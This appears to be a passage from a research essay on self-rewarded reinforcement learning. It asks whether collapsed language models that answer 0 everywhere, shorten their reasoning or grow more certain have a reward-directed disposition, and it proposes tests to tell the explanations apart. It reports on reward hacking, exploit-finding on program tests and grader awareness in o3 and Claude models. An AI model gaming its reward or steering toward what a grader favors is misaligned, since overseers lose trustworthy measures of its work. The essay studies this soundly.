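- **What the model can read.** A language model can see a test file or a statement of how its answer will be graded, and it has probably read about cheating on tests. Nothing in the prompt mentions a certainty reward, and under majority voting the model never sees the other samples. CoinRun is closer in this respect, since its agent learned about the reward only through training. The method of Højmark and colleagues could partly bridge the gap, with documents claiming that the grader rewards either confident or hesitant answers. A model with a general shift toward confidence should behave much the same after reading either set.

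- **How the score rises.** A program passes or fails a fixed test regardless of how likely the model was to write it. A certainty reward rises when the same response becomes more probable. If each token's probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the average log probability goes from −0.69 to −0.11 without any change in the text. Reinforcing almost any response can therefore raise a certainty reward, and the model doesn't need to find an exploit or choose to use it.

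- **Demonstrations.** Taylor and colleagues and EleutherAI taught exploits by imitation, and Khalifa and colleagues began with a few examples of cheating. When they removed those examples for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, hacking stayed near zero throughout the later reinforcement learning. Self-rewarded training reinforces only the model's own samples, so its degenerate behavior can't come from demonstrations of this kind in the training data.

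- **Remaining ability.** A model has to be competent to choose a grader or invent an exploit for an unfamiliar task. Many of the collapsed models in self-rewarded training are small base models that can no longer answer simple questions. If one of them failed to choose the lenient grader, it might only have failed to understand the choice. A fair test would need a checkpoint from early in the collapse, when the model can still follow the question.

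- **Evidence of a choice.** An exploit such as rewriting a test is easy to tell apart from an honest attempt. High certainty and agreement among samples are harder to interpret, as are the boxed zeros after correct derivations.

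## What carry-over would and would not show about the model's aim

Suppose that a model trained on mathematics, with its own confidence as the reward, starts to cut its reasoning short on code as well. This carry-over would be evidence against overfitting to mathematics, but it wouldn't show that the model has learned to pursue the reward. A general shift in the model's behavior would look the same, and telling the two apart would take other tests.

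### The missing premise

The argument for an aim has three premises:

1. The degenerate behavior raises the self-generated reward during training.
2. The same behavior appears in a held-out domain.
3. Local overfitting would not produce it there.
4. Therefore, the model has a disposition aimed at the reward.

The first premise is usually true. A model that gives the same answer to every problem always matches its own majority answer, and in Jin and colleagues' code runs, certainty rose as responses got shorter.

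The evidence for the second is mostly indirect. Mathematics scores fell after certainty training on code, but nobody reported how long the mathematics responses were.

The third is true almost by definition, but a physics question that asks for a boxed number might still resemble the training prompts enough to trigger a habit tied to that format.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion requires a fourth, that local overfitting and a reward-directed disposition are the only possibilities. A general shift is also possible, and it would also produce carry-over.

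Some invented numbers show how little carry-over helps. Suppose that a researcher initially gives local overfitting a probability of 40%, a general shift 50% and a disposition 10%. Suppose also that carry-over has a 5% chance of appearing under local overfitting and a 70% chance under either of the others. Once it appears, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{disposition} \mid \text{carry-over}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.7} \approx 0.16$$

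The probability of a general shift rises to about 80%, which is still five times the probability of a disposition. Only a result that is more likely under one explanation than the other can change that ratio. For example, a result with a 60% chance under a disposition and a 5% chance under a general shift would change the odds from 5 to 1 against a disposition to 12 to 5 in its favor.

### Why certainty rewards make this harder

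A certainty reward needs only the model's token probabilities, so a program can compute it on any text. As Jin and colleagues point out, self-certainty, token entropy and probability disparity depend only on the distribution the model drew each token from, not on which token it drew. A model that becomes more certain on all text therefore scores higher on all of it, whether or not it aims for a higher score.

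The simplest case is a change in sharpness alone. Let $\ell_v$ be the model's logit for token $v$, and suppose that training multiplies every logit on every prompt by a common factor $c$:

$$p_c(v) = \frac{e^{c\ell_v}}{\sum_u e^{c\ell_u}}$$

The order of the tokens stays the same, so the model's greedy response to every prompt stays the same too. But the two certainty measures change at the rates

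$$\frac{dH}{dc} = -c\,\operatorname{Var}_{p_c}(\ell), \qquad \frac{d}{dc}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_c) = \mathbb{E}_{p_c}[\ell] - \bar\ell$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the plain average of the logits over the vocabulary. For positive $c$, entropy can only fall and self-certainty can only rise. For example, doubling $c$ turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Entropy falls from 0.90 to 0.59, and the gap between the top two tokens grows from 0.30 to 0.59. This would happen in a recipe or a poem as readily as in a proof.

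Lu and colleagues found that certainty also became more uneven within responses as self-certainty training continued. This does not by itself show a more selective change, because multiplying all logits by a common factor $c$ would also make certainty more uneven. Where the model is already nearly certain, self-certainty is approximately $c(\ell_{\max} - \bar\ell) - \log V$, so doubling $c$ roughly doubles the differences in self-certainty between such positions.

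Researchers can check how much of a change in a held-out domain comes from a sharper output distribution by sampling the original model at a lower temperature, which multiplies all its logits by the same constant greater than one. If this reproduces the trained model's certainty and answers on code, the change there can be explained without assuming that the model learned a disposition.

They can also split the gain in reward into two parts. Let $r_\theta(y)$ be the score that model $\theta$ gives to text $y$, and let a prime mark the model after training and the text it writes:

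$$r_{\theta'}(y') - r_\theta(y) = \underbrace{r_{\theta'}(y) - r_\theta(y)}_{\text{same text, new probabilities}} + \underbrace{r_{\theta'}(y') - r_{\theta'}(y)}_{\text{new text}}$$

Suppose the code responses written before training have an average log probability of −0.50 under the original model and −0.20 under the trained one, while the trained model's own responses average −0.12. The total gain is 0.38, and 0.30 of it would have occurred without any change in the text. Only the remaining 0.08 could reflect a choice of what to write, and a general shift might also explain that.

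A more basic problem is that any firm habit earns a high certainty reward. A model that almost always stops after one line of code is certain about stopping there, and a model that almost always repeats itself is certain about the repetition, so both score highly. This makes it hard to find a domain where a different form of behavior would raise the reward, which a test for a reward-directed disposition requires.

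A frozen scorer, like the one van Niekerk and colleagues used, would avoid this. Suppose the score is sequence probability and a prompt asks for a well-known text of 200 tokens. If the frozen scorer assigns each correct token a probability of 0.99, the whole text scores 0.13. If it assigns a probability of 0.001 to stopping mid-sentence, a response that stops there scores at most 0.001. A model that had learned a habit of answering briefly would stop early, while one that pursued the score would recite the whole text.

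Majority voting is less of a problem because it requires answers that a program can compare. But sharpening still raises agreement on any question with a short answer, whether or not the model has an aim.

### Reward hacking without an aim

Researchers often call collapse "reward hacking", which makes it sound deliberate. The formal definition by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, requires no aim in the model. It compares a true reward with a proxy, the reward that training actually uses. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ (a rule for choosing actions) earns under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies for which

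$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

One example is a cleaning robot whose owner values the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic then earns more reward than cleaning both the bedroom and kitchen, although the owner would prefer to have those two rooms cleaned. A robot on a fixed timer could follow either policy without representing the reward.

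The same comparison works for majority voting. Suppose a model solves 60% of its problems and 70% of its samples match the majority. A model that always answers 0 might solve only 2%, but all its samples match. It does better on the proxy and worse on the true reward, so this pair of rewards is hackable. Skalse and colleagues use "optimising" to mean a search process, such as gradient descent, that tends to move toward policies with a higher proxy reward. The search is part of the training algorithm and need not take place inside the model.

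They also prove that, over all stochastic policies, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank every policy the same way or one of them is constant. The proof relies on the average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action. Certainty rewards aren't linear in this way. A policy certain of answer A and one certain of answer B both have zero entropy, but an even mixture of them has entropy $\log 2$. So the theorem doesn't directly cover certainty rewards, although the comparison of policies still makes sense for them.

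*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we cannot infer how well a trained policy will perform from the fact that a pair of rewards is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) addresses this by defining reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that pushes the true reward below a base policy's level. By this standard, a self-rewarded model that has lost half of its early gain is not reward hacking until its accuracy falls below what it was before training.

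This definition of reward hacking doesn't require an aim either. By contrast, Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization depends on whether a goal explains the behavior better than a fixed rule. A study can therefore show reward hacking by measuring reward and accuracy, but it needs further evidence to show that the model pursues the reward.

### Selection by reward and pursuit of reward

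In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that training on a reward doesn't generally produce a model that pursues that reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

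His argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, and GRPO works in the same way. For a prompt $x$, the basic update from $G$ sampled responses is

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\eta}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The reward affects training only through the advantage $A_i$, which the model never receives as an input. Training tends to strengthen whatever computation produced a high-scoring response, whether or not that computation involved the reward.

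Turner also rejects the claim that selecting agents for high reward must produce agents that want reward. Evolution selected organisms for genetic fitness, but few organisms pursue genetic fitness as a goal. Selection can't distinguish things that always occur together. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects as for earning reward. Likewise, once 0 wins nearly every vote, training selects just as strongly for "write 0" as for "agree with the other samples". Writing 0 is much simpler, and the model can do it without knowing that other samples exist.

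*Two notions of a goal* separates success metrics, which guide learning, from target states, which an agent acts to bring about. The two can be distinguished once training stops, because the agent still chooses actions but no longer learns from feedback. In most held-out tests, the parameters are frozen and no program computes a vote or a certainty score, so the reward can influence a response only through the changes training already made to the model. When a model trains on the test problems themselves, the two can't be separated this way, because the reward is still changing the model as it answers.

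*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a forum question, reports that the writer gwern disagrees with Turner and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. It asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter.

Turner has also withdrawn his argument that, early in training, an agent would have no thoughts about reward for the updates to reinforce. A language model has been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins.

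Højmark and colleagues found that a late o3 checkpoint did what it believed the grader would reward, which shows that training on a reward can make a model responsive to its grader. Their experiments don't establish whether such a model values reward for its own sake or satisfies the grader to protect some other objective. Either would count as a reward-directed disposition here.

The published responses of self-rewarded models don't discuss the reward, but the models could still have been aware of it. Højmark and colleagues cite a finding by Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the response mentioned grading.

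### The best case for a disposition

The best evidence for a disposition is that the failures fit the rewards. Rewarding sequence probability led to short responses, rewards averaged over tokens led to repetition, and majority voting led to one answer for every problem. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, rewarding self-certainty caused collapse in every setting, while rewarding agreement with the majority vote improved models specialized in mathematics. If training only damaged the model's abilities, the failures should look more alike.

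But these forms come from different training runs. Each run reinforced whatever scored well under its own reward, so selection alone would make the failures fit the rewards. Comparing runs therefore doesn't test for a disposition, which would have to appear within a single trained model.

There is also evidence that a model can keep its ability while its scored output changes. In some science responses, the model derived the right result and then put 0 in the box, so only the part counted in the vote changed.

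Ordinary credit assignment can explain this. Split a response into its reasoning $c$ and its final answer $a$:

$$\log \pi(c, a \mid x) = \log \pi(c \mid x) + \log \pi(a \mid x, c)$$

The vote depends only on $a$. Once the model writes 0 whatever its reasoning says, the advantage is independent of the reasoning, and the average update to the reasoning is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(c\mid x)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[A]\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla_\theta\log\pi(c\mid x)\bigr] = 0$$

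because the gradient of a log probability always averages to zero over the model's own samples. On average, then, the vote puts pressure only on the answer. This doesn't explain why 0 first became popular, but it does explain how the reasoning could survive after that without any aim on the model's part. In the DAPO run of Shafayat and colleagues, where the reasoning disappeared as well, shared parameters or noisy updates may have spread the damage.

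Some collapsed code models recovered after 40 steps of verified training, which also suggests that their ability had survived. But those steps changed the parameters, so the training could have replaced one habit with another. A model that pursued the reward might change its behavior as soon as it learned of the new reward, before any further training.

### An illustration with multiple-choice questions

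As an illustration, take an imaginary model that majority-vote training on mathematics has taught to answer 0 to every problem. It now receives 100 multiple-choice questions on history, with options A to D and no 0 among them. The correct letters are evenly spread, and the model answered 60 of the questions correctly before training. The three explanations predict:

| Explanation | Typical answer | Accuracy | Agreement among samples |
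|---|---|---|---|
| Local overfitting | Different letters, as before training | About 60% | As before training |
| Fixed habit from a general shift | 0 | 0% | Complete, but on an invalid answer |
| Reward-directed disposition | One available letter, such as C | About 25% | Complete, on a valid answer |

The comparison works only if the voting program ignores any answer other than the four letters. If it accepts anything in the answer box, 0 still wins every vote, and a model that pursues agreement has no reason to stop answering 0. The model would also have to infer the restriction from the instruction to choose a letter, because every 0 counted during training.

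Choosing C every time would be good evidence for a disposition, but not proof. The model might have undergone a general shift toward the first or simplest value available, which could be 0 in mathematics and A in a list of options. Sharpening could also magnify a slight preference for one letter. For example, if the original model gives A a probability of 28% and each other letter 24% on questions it can't answer, multiplying the logits by 20 would raise A to 88%. Sampling the original model at a low temperature would reveal such a preference, and rearranging the options would show whether the model prefers a position or a particular answer.

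A disposition could also be harder to detect than the table suggests. The vote compares only samples for the same question, so the model could make its samples agree by always giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Its accuracy would not fall, and it would look as if it had only become more consistent.

Researchers could make the test more informative by adding 0 as a wrong option to some questions and varying which letter it appears under. A model that prefers the value 0 should choose it under any letter, while a model that aims only to give consistent answers could ignore it. The models that Zhou and colleagues trained on mathematics answered multiple-choice science questions, but they had not learned to give the same answer to every problem, so their results don't show how a model with that habit would respond.

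### When the behavior does not transfer

A failure to transfer would not rule out a disposition because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model may seek reward only on certain kinds of input. Their results varied even between programming tasks. Over the o3 training run, sensitivity to the grader's supposed preferences about coding style rose clearly on short Python tasks and on the task with the broken promise. The increase was smaller and the evidence was mixed on ethical dilemmas and longer programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues don't know whether those tasks prompted less reward-seeking or the model recalled the invented documents less often.

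A model may also have a disposition that it cannot act on in some held-out domains. There is no simple way to take a vote on short stories, so a model that seeks agreement on final answers could still write normal stories. Those stories would be little evidence of what it would do on another task with short answers. Certainty rewards are defined for stories too, so a model that seeks certainty could act on that aim there.

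A disposition might even appear only on prompts much like those in training. Held-out tests could then never distinguish it from local overfitting, but changing the prompts within the training domain could. For example, researchers could take the model that always answers 0 and tell it, on ordinary mathematics problems, that only answers from 1 to 9 count. If it switched to always answering 1, that would be stronger evidence of a disposition than if it answered 0 to a physics question.

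### Tests that could separate the explanations

The most direct test is to change what the model believes about the reward, as Højmark and colleagues did. For a model trained by majority vote, one copy could read that the grader rewards agreement among samples while users want correct answers, and another copy could read the reverse. The grader and users must be described as wanting different things because, in the group's preliminary experiments, describing only one party's preferences shifted behavior about equally whichever party it was. The models had inferred that the party they were trained to please shared those preferences.

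A collapsed model's behavior may also be too extreme for ordinary percentages. Højmark and colleagues therefore compare the rates $R_1$ and $R_2$ of a behavior in the two copies by their log-odds:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A fall from 99.9% to 99% is less than one percentage point, but the odds fall by a factor of ten, so $\Delta$ is 2.3. The original model needs the same test, because it may already respond to such documents. Finding no difference would be weak evidence, since the documents might have failed to change the model's beliefs. Positive results can vary widely between models. Training on exploits made gpt-oss-120b far more responsive to the grader's supposed preference, but in Kimi K2.5 it raised the average shift only from 2 to 15 percentage points.

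Deleting a shared direction, as Ding did in a small Transformer, tests whether behavior in two domains has a common cause. It is less useful for identifying an aim, because such a direction could also correspond to a disposition. According to an Anthropic report that Højmark and colleagues cite, steering Claude Fable 5's internal activity away from its representation of the grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. Researchers who found a removable direction in a self-rewarded model would still need to find out what it represents, for instance by checking whether it also activates when the model reads about votes or graders.

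How far the behavior spreads from the training domain mainly helps determine whether the model has overfit locally. A general shift in behavior should usually weaken as tasks share less with the training problems, but one such as a bias toward certainty could affect nearly all tasks equally. A disposition to seek reward might be strong in a distant domain and absent from a nearby one, depending on where the model can recognize a way to raise the reward.

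| Test | Local overfitting | General shift | Reward-directed disposition | Has it been run on self-rewarded models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the form adapt to the new domain? | No change in the new domain | The same habit or the same rise in certainty | A new form, if that is what raises the reward there | No. Models trained on program tests have found new exploits on new tasks. |
| Does the model keep its ability? | Yes, in the new domain | Yes or no, depending on which shared parameters changed | Yes, at least enough to produce what the reward favors | Partly. There are examples from the training domain and recovery on code, but no direct held-out test. |
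| Does the effect fade with distance from training? | It disappears just beyond similar prompts | It usually fades, unless the change affects all text | It depends on whether the model recognizes a way to raise the reward | Partly. Loss of variety was weaker on science than on mathematics, in models that had not collapsed. |
| Does behavior respond to information about the reward? | No more than in the original model | No more than in the original model | Yes, and it follows the reward described | No. Researchers have run it only on models trained with outside rewards. |
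| Does deleting a shared direction remove the effect? | There is no held-out effect to remove | Yes, in both domains | Possibly, if the direction encodes the disposition | Only in a small Transformer, on one task and during training. |
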